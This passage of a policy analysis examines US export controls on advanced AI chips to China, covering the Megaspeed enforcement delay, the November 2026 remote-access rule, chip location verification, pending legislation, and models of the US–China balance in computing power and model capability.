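The case also shows how slowly the government acted. According to the official timeline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), Commerce began examining Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS inspected a site and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list. Huang says Nvidia did so because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let its inspectors look in all the boxes. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary only in late November 2026, according to the Austrian magazine trend's *Sanktionen gegen Megaspeed und Alibaba-Tochter* (2026). In the 17 months between, Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed, but server makers and resellers had no Entity List entry to warn them to do the same.

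BIS could have acted earlier, without a public listing, by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells an exporter that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, has asked Commerce for a list of all such letters sent since January 2025.

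The criminal investigation may explain part of the delay. Senator Maria Cantwell says Commerce suspended its own inquiry after the Justice Department asked for the case. Criminal investigators often prefer not to alert a suspect, but that would be a weak reason for delay here because Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that BIS was interested in it.

### What the remote-access rule requires

The rule of 19 November 2026 regulates rented computing indirectly, through the export of the chips. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of 758 H200s, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews these applications case by case. A Chinese company applying to buy the same chips for its own data centre abroad would face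 a presumption of denial, so the rules now favour renting over buying.

Under the export regulations, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the company ignored the facts or avoided learning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by never asking who the tenants are, though it has a defence if it asks properly and a customer lies convincingly.

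The licence requirement continues after the first sale. If a data centre in Norway opened with only European tenants and later rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence for the change, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. The requirement also applies to chips built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not cover them.

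BIS also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. A provider that rented a Chinese company 400 H200s at each of two sites would exceed the threshold only if the sites were linked. The agency's explanation is less clear about several customers at one site, because it refers in some places to computing power for "an entity" and in others for "companies". The difference could matter to an operator with ten unrelated Chinese tenants that each rent 100 H200s.

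The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less of a security threat. This helps ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. But the same chips could train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its tenant is running.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, and a decision can take months, as it did for G42 and Humain. Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to change the rule before the deadline.

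The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because an operator that installs chips there does not export them and BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer that lost access to 5,000 H200s in Malaysia could therefore rent 5,000 in Texas and train the same model. One reason to treat the Texas data centre differently is that American authorities can inspect it and subpoena its records.

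### Objections from industry

Data centre operators will have to do much more checking. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, tells companies to expect similar burdens from a bill on remote access, including customer verification and records of individual transactions. One reply is that the November rule's threshold is high. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 758 H200s would cost about $16.6 million a year, and a provider should know who is behind a contract of that size. Identifying the user is harder when the contract is with a reseller, which may have its own customers and resellers.

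Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for companies to raise in their comments. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That could leave a cloud company with idle chips in one part of its network while customers wait in another. BIS could reply that without a rule for linked sites, a provider could avoid the threshold by splitting a large order among several buildings.

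EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS announced the rule without giving a figure for the computing power involved. This makes the rule's benefits and drawbacks harder to compare.

Companies are already going further than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. Supporters of the rule may welcome this caution after the Megaspeed affair, but it also hurts customers with no ties to China. It will probably last until BIS shows which applications it will approve.

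### Location checks and inspections

A chip can help prove where it is. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. It could be in the Malaysian state of Johor but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The check depends on the key staying inside the chip.

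Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Nvidia introduced its location software as an option for customers, and a smuggler would not choose to install it. If the law required location checks, officials would have a reason to inspect a site when a chip there stopped responding to them. Chips still in their boxes can't respond, so buyers would also need a deadline for connecting them. Location checks also can't detect restricted users who access chips remotely, because those chips are where they should be.

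As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced chips, and would require exporters to report evidence of diversion. The bill has support in both parties, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. One objection is that foreign buyers may fear that a chip able to report its location also lets the US government switch it off. The timing method doesn't need an off switch, though buyers would want independent experts to confirm that a chip doesn't have one.

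More inspectors would help too. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects, and an officer visiting two a week would need more than a year to see them all. Inspectors also need a reliable way to identify the hardware. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants used replica servers to pass American inspections, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inspectors would be harder to deceive if they could check a cryptographically signed response from each chip instead of counting racks.

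### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The Act would let BIS regulate foreign users' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic backers, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate has not passed it.

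The Act would allow BIS to require a licence for the rental itself. BIS could then regulate rentals from data centres in the United States, which the November rule cannot cover because the chips there never leave the country. Tang and Tran add that carrying out the Act would require more customer screening, like banks' identity checks. A provider would also have to check the companies behind its direct customers, since a restricted user can rent through an intermediary.

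American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that an earlier version of the bill, together with a separate bill on exports of AI systems, would probably limit AI development in the United States. How much the Act limited development would depend on the rules BIS wrote under it. If BIS kept the current threshold and applied it only to companies from arms-embargoed countries, a foreign start-up renting 100 H200s would not need a licence, although its provider might still ask who owned it. BIS could later lower the threshold or cover more countries without going back to Congress.

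## How export volumes change the balance of computing power between the US and China

Chinese developers get computing power from licensed, smuggled and rented chips, as well as chips made in China. The effect of selling China another 100,000 chips therefore depends on how much computing power it already gets from the other sources. It also depends on whether American suppliers can make 100,000 more chips or have to divert chips meant for other customers.

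### A simple model of the balance

With every term in H100-equivalents, the Chinese side of the balance is:

China's gain in a year = domestic output + licensed imports + smuggled chips + rented capacity

Domestic output covers accelerators that Chinese companies design, even if some parts are foreign. Licensed imports are the chips that arrive in China, not the larger number that BIS approves. Rented capacity is the part of foreign data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. Each chip should count only once. A server that Alibaba rents in Malaysia counts as rented capacity, but if someone later ships it to Shenzhen, it moves to the smuggled total.

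The United States and its partners get whatever US-designed chips China does not import, smuggle or rent. Suppose American companies supply 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, none of which go to China, and China makes 1 million. The ratio is 10 to 1. If American companies export 1 million to China and can't increase production, the ratio falls to 9 to 2, or 4.5 to 1. If they can make another million to fill the order, it falls to 10 to 2, or 5 to 1. Most of the change comes from China's total doubling, rather than from other buyers getting fewer chips.

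The first million exported does the most to the ratio. With fixed supply, a second million would take it from 4.5 to about 2.7.

Exporting a chip can reduce the computing power available to other buyers by more than the chip itself provides. An H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a B200 carries eight. If memory is the scarce part, the stacks in 1 million H200s could have supplied 750,000 B200s, which are worth 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The balance in the example would then be 8.3 to 2. IFP makes the same general point, that moving factory capacity from Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300) to older Hopper chips reduces the world's total computing power.

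The model assumes that imports do not reduce China's own production. This is reasonable for now because Huawei can sell everything it makes. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad.

### What Huawei makes

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI, in a study of the company's production plans, estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. They come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate divides the chips by the memory they use:

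| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 3.2 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950 is newer than the 910C but performs fewer calculations per second. TSMC made many of the 910C's processor dies, which Huawei obtained despite the controls, while the 950 depends mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips from a given process work, only about 12 percent of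 800-square-millimetre dies would.

The two versions of the 950 have the same processor. Huawei puts slower memory in the 950PR and uses that chip to process prompts, which depends mostly on arithmetic. It saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can produce answers faster.

The 910C's rating of 0.76 overstates its performance for some work. Epoch AI compares the chip's 16-bit speed with the H100's because the 910C can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic natively. A developer training in 8-bit would get about half as much from a 910C as the rating suggests.

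Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, more than five times as many as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that it has almost twice the rack's computing power. Linking chips helps a customer who needs one large system, but it doesn't add to China's total computing power, because the same chips would have been available anyway. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in its next system. At that size, the system can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so its performance will depend heavily on software.

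Software has been a weakness for Chinese chips. Huawei sent its own engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan claims it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, the software gap has narrowed a good deal.

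### Memory, fabrication and the machines that make chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than anything else in 2026. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before US export controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that about two-fifths of the computing power Huawei produces that year depends on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

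Chinese suppliers will replace only part of this. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic case, Huawei would produce 12 million to 18 million in 2030.

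As memory becomes less scarce, the quality of the processors will matter more. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's older lithography machines have to expose some layers several times, which is slower and produces more defective chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip until at least 2030.

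Controls on chipmaking equipment are therefore the main way the US influences the first term in the model, but they have gaps. Huawei hopes to get around its lithography problem by stacking two layers of circuits, and Epoch AI finds that the controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Some tools are restricted only if they come from certain countries. For example, the controls cover Lam Research's machines for one etching step but not those of its Japanese rival, Tokyo Electron.

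The proposed MATCH Act aims to address such differences by bringing allied countries' equipment controls into line with American ones. Nanos and colleagues list it among the legislation still pending in December 2026. Closer alignment would have little effect on chip production in 2026 or 2027, since SMIC and CXMT already own the machines they need for it, but it could slow the expansion planned for later years. Huawei does not plan to use stacked circuits in an Ascend chip until 2030.

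Equipment controls also make chip exports matter more, because each exported chip reduces the American lead by more when China makes fewer chips of its own. In the example above, China made 1 million H100-equivalents, and exporting another million cut the American lead from 10 times China's computing power to 4.5 times, a fall of 55 percent. If China had made 2 million, the same exports would have cut the lead from 5 times to 3 times, a fall of 40 percent.

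### The balance in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about 26 times Huawei's output. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* put Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs at about 3 million H100-equivalents for the second and third quarters combined, which brings the American total to 26 million. Including chips from AMD and Amazon, and Google's from the rest of the year, would raise it further.

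The Nvidia figure may be too high. It averages 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip, but a B300 equals only about 2.5 when measured by 8-bit speed. The higher average is therefore possible only if the figure includes large shipments of the faster Rubin chips or takes 4-bit speed into account. Epoch AI itself notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. If all 5.9 million chips were B300s measured by 8-bit speed, Nvidia's output would be about 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 17 times Huawei's.

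Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic production, which makes the national total about 1.1 million. Licensed imports have added little. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025 and early November 2026.

The other two terms are much less certain. Cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* adds that they do not appear to tell the US government either. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of the AI computing power China uses. If that share also held for this year's additions, these two sources would add about 1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as China makes.

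The table applies the model to these figures, starting from 26 million H100-equivalents of US-designed supply and 1.1 million of Chinese output. Each entry is the number of H100-equivalents the United States and its partners gain for each one China gains.

| H200s exported to China | Fixed supply | Supply grows to fill the order | Fixed supply, with 1 million smuggled or rented |
|---|---|---|---|
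| None | 23.6 | 23.6 | 11.9 |
| 100,000 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 million | 11.9 | 12.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 million | 7.7 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 million | 5.6 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

The 40,000 H200s that Grunewald counts would lower the ratio from 23.6 to 22.8. The chips that BIS had approved by May, equivalent to about 1 million H100s, would have halved it. Whether chip supply can grow has little effect on the ratio at any of these volumes, but it matters a great deal to the buyers who would otherwise have had the chips.

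The amount smuggled and rented matters much more. Suppose officials wanted to keep a lead of at least 10 to 1, a figure chosen only for illustration. With fixed supply, the most they could export is:

maximum exports = (US and partners' gain − 10 × China's gain) ÷ 11

Both gains are calculated before any licensed exports. The divisor is 11 because each exported chip subtracts one from the American total and adds one to the Chinese total, which is multiplied by ten. If China smuggled and rented no chips, the limit would be about 1.4 million H200s. If it obtained 1 million H100-equivalents through smuggling and renting, the limit would drop to about 360,000. If Nvidia's output also matched the lower estimate, the lead would already be below 10 to 1, and officials could not allow any exports.

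AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that current controls do not protect America's relative advantage in computing power. The January 2026 cap limits the volume of each product, but BIS would need a figure for rented computing capacity before it could target a ratio of US to Chinese computing power.

### Why estimates of Chinese output disagree

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will be under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, with an uncertainty range that goes no higher than 6 percent. In December 2025, IFP had forecast that China's output would be only 1 to 2 percent of the United States'. The estimates differ largely because of how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is available to Huawei and which chips need it. If Epoch AI counted only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's. Most of the rest comes from the 950PR, which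 doesn't use HBM, and from chips made with an old stockpile of foreign HBM.

A forecast that treats high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a firm limit will underestimate China's computing power when Huawei designs a chip that works without it. But counting the 950PR in H100-equivalents overstates its performance for some work, because its memory bandwidth is only a third of the H200's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year. The Council's other main estimate is that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce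 for itself until 2028 or 2029. This fits Epoch's figures better, since that many H200s would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

The comparison also depends on software quality. If poor software let developers get only half of the rated performance from Ascend chips, China's output would be worth about 550,000 H100-equivalents, and the starting ratio in the table would be 47 to 1 instead of 24 to 1. Exporting 1 million H200s would then cut the ratio to 16 to 1, a steeper fall than if the Ascend chips reached their rated performance.

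### Scenario studies of selling Hopper and Blackwell chips

In late 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) published two studies of how large chip sales to China would affect the American lead in computing power produced during 2026. The first covered the B30A, a chip with about half the performance and half the price of a B300. The second covered the H200.

| Scenario | US advantage in 2026 |
|---|---|
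| B30A study: no exports, no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| B30A study: B30A exports approved | Under 4 to 1 |
| B30A study: most aggressive exports, including similar chips from other US companies | 1.1 to 1 in China's favour |
| H200 study: no exports, no smuggling | 21 to 1 at 8 bits, 49 to 1 at 4 bits |
| H200 study: unlimited exports, 8 bits | Between 4.0 and 1.3 to 1 |
| H200 study: unlimited exports, 4 bits | Between 6.7 and 2.1 to 1 |

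Most of the range within each row comes from Chinese demand. In the H200 study, IFP assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have spent on B30As but get only 70 percent as much computing power. It also assumed that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. If buyers spent less, the US lead would be larger. IFP also assumed that some smuggling of Blackwell chips would continue if only the H200 was legal, and that in some cases Nvidia would make fewer Blackwells to make more H200s.

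Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic alone raises the starting point from 21 to 49. Blackwell chips run faster with 4-bit numbers, but Hopper chips cannot calculate with them, and IFP assumed the same of Huawei's chips. That is true of older Ascends such as the 910C, but the Ascend 950 runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which would lower the 4-bit figure. Industry contacts told IFP in 2025 that companies were not yet training models in a way that used Blackwell's 4-bit speed, so the 8-bit figures were the better guide to training then.

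The assumption about demand is now outdated. IFP wrote that China had placed no restrictions on chips as good as the H200 and that Chinese companies would want large numbers of them. The companies did want them, but the Chinese government then kept most of them out. The US government also limited sales by setting a cap in its January rule.

The growth of American supply has also changed the results. On the figures above, with fixed supply and no smuggling or rental, China would have to import about 4.3 million H200s in 2026 to reduce the US lead to 4 to 1, and 10.7 million to reduce it to 1.3 to 1. At $30,000 each, 10.7 million chips would cost about $320 billion. The more extreme scenarios now look out of reach with the H200, though a newer chip with more computing power per dollar would make them easier to approach.

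IFP assumed that imports would add to Chinese production instead of replacing it, and Huawei's full order book shows that this has held up. IFP's broader point that the quantity sold matters has held up too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an IFP estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions, and argues that the key question is whether the United States sells it a few hundred thousand or several million. In the table above, selling 300,000 H200s would leave the United States with a lead of about 18 to 1, while selling 3 million would leave it with a lead of less than 6 to 1.

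### Yearly additions, installed stock and the largest cluster

The ratios so far compare the computing power each side gains in a year. The American lead is smaller when measured by the installed stock, meaning all the chips still in use. According to Epoch AI's import data, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China made itself, a lead of about 7 to 1 for the United States alone. The stock includes chips from years when Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 or the H20, and when Huawei still had dies from TSMC.

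Imports also affect the stock of computing power more slowly than they affect the balance of new computing power. Suppose China held a tenth of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and each side then added the amounts in the table's first row, without smuggling or rental. By the end of the year, the American lead in stock would rise from 9 to 1 to about 15 to 1. If the United States exported 1 million H200s from a fixed supply, the lead would rise only to about 11 to 1. The exports would halve the American lead in new computing power but reduce the lead in stock by less than a third.

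Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. That comparison leaves out chips that Chinese developers use in other countries. A developer in Beijing who rents B200s in Malaysia still depends on Nvidia, but those chips appear in Malaysia's total.

The largest single cluster matters more for training a big model than either country's total computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest clusters, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Four finished buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them showed signs of operation, such as moving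 fans and what looked like vapour above a cooling tower. Based on what Huawei was selling when each building opened, they estimated that Horinger was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

Those chips amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because no outsider has seen the chips, and a building with powerful cooling could still be half empty. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre regions and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

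Huawei's Horinger site is expensive for the computing power it provides. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $50,000 at Amazon's site in Indiana. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then Meta's Hyperion could have 3.7 million, according to Epoch AI's list of the largest sites.

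Other Chinese companies may build larger clusters sooner. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who say DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Those chips would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Horinger. They would be half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait for next year's production.

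Imports could change this comparison faster than either of the others. If a single Chinese company bought 500,000 H200s and connected them at one site, it would have a cluster six times as powerful as Horinger and nearly half as powerful as Colossus 2. The United States and its partners would still have gained 16 times as much computing power as China that year, assuming no smuggling or rental. If ten companies each bought 50,000 H200s instead, the national ratio would be the same, but none would have a cluster as large as Horinger.

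## The argument that exporting fewer protects the US lead

Chip exports can shrink the American lead in computing power, but that matters only if the lead is worth something. People who want fewer exports rely on five premises:

1. More computing power gives a country more capable AI and lets it use more of it.
2. China cannot soon replace American chips with its own.
3. China would use some of the added capability for its military, cyber operations or surveillance.
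4. A lead of the size at stake has strategic value.
5. These gains outweigh the costs of restriction.

### Who wants fewer exports

Members of Congress from both parties make this case. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, says that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, says that almost nobody outside Huang's circle and the administration wants the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She supports the same controls as Scott, who wants to win the race, but she wants to slow it down and have Congress rein in AI development at home.

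Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, argues in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (FDD, 2026) that even small H200 sales help both China's AI companies and its military. In a 2026 CNAS publication, Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, calls for Washington to "go on offense against China's AI developers".

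Anthropic is the most prominent supporter of this argument among AI companies. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes Anthropic as arguing that the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially if they had fewer chips, so its claims need as much checking as Nvidia's.

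### Efficient models and the value of more chips

Chinese developers have built strong models with little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The model scored 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Grok 3, which xAI had released nine months earlier, scored 139 with about 83 times as much computation.

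Supporters of controls reply that efficiency multiplies computing power rather than replacing it. If a new method lets every developer get three times as much from each chip, a country with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage. A developer that is short of chips can make up for it only with methods that its rivals lack. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, which American companies can copy while keeping most of their own secret. A comparison of models from the same period also supports the argument. GPT-5, which OpenAI released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking came out, scored 150 with about 16 times as much computation, although Epoch AI calls the computation estimate speculative.

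If the reply is right, a lead in chips can be converted roughly into a lead in time. Effective computing power is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose it grows by a factor of g each year in both countries, and the leader has R times as much as the follower. Then the follower reaches the leader's present level after:

lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g

Suppose computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that g is 12. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027 if enforcement does not improve. That ratio gives a lag of 8.7 months. Doubling the ratio to twelve adds only 3.3 months, because the lag depends on the ratio's logarithm.

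Chinese developers can also shorten the lag through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The weaker model can then learn from good solutions without repeating the work needed to find them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported on 20 November that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

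Distillation makes capability depend less on chips, but the developer still needs chips to train the underlying model and can copy only what an American company has released. A company that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leaders, but it will struggle to overtake them. Chip controls would therefore protect more of the American lead if American companies also prevented this copying.

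Training a model cheaply also doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to serve each user. If two countries had identical models and one had ten times as many chips, that country could run ten times as many AI agents on research, programming or other work.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Chinese executives have said for years that they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could put a lot of computing power into research.

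The complaints grew after the November rule on remote access. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the company might take longer to develop a future model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Chinese buyers have also been paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, which suggests the shortage is more than an excuse for late products.

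An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected this rented capacity to grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Another analyst thinks start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent from Chinese rivals instead. Moonshot makes the best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download.

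Zhipu is a difficult case for supporters of controls because cutting off its direct purchases of American chips did not keep it far from the frontier. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in 2026 US government testers rated a Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released to date. Zhipu may have rented American chips or learned from American models, and it has adapted its software to Huawei's chips.

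### How many months Chinese models trail

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a testing body within the Commerce Department, measured the gap using a statistical method that gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

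V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on the tests CAISI chose. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so a developer could not have prepared for those. On a public programming test, V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On a private one, V4 Pro solved 44 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 78 percent.

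Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only hacking ability. Most of these comparisons are between open and closed models, but the best open models have mostly been Chinese.

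| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by task length | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
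| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days (64 when its weights came out) |

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests over several years, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." Once most models do well on an old test, the leading model has little room to score higher. Percentages such as the gap of about 3 percent in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) can also mislead, because a small difference in score can represent months of work. None of the comparisons includes models that companies have kept private.

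The formula gives a lag of 8.7 months, which is close to CAISI's result but almost three times Raschka's. If Raschka's figure is more accurate, Chinese developers are getting more from their chips than the formula assumes, through better methods or distillation.

Forecasters expect the gap between US and Chinese models to widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and American companies act against distillation. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, relays a CNBC forecast that the gap could grow through 2027. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented computing power in 2027 and their models still trail by only three months, it will be hard to argue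 that a lack of chips is what holds them back.

### Whether China can replace American chips

China cannot replace American chips in 2027. Huawei makes under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is running at 98 percent of capacity. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

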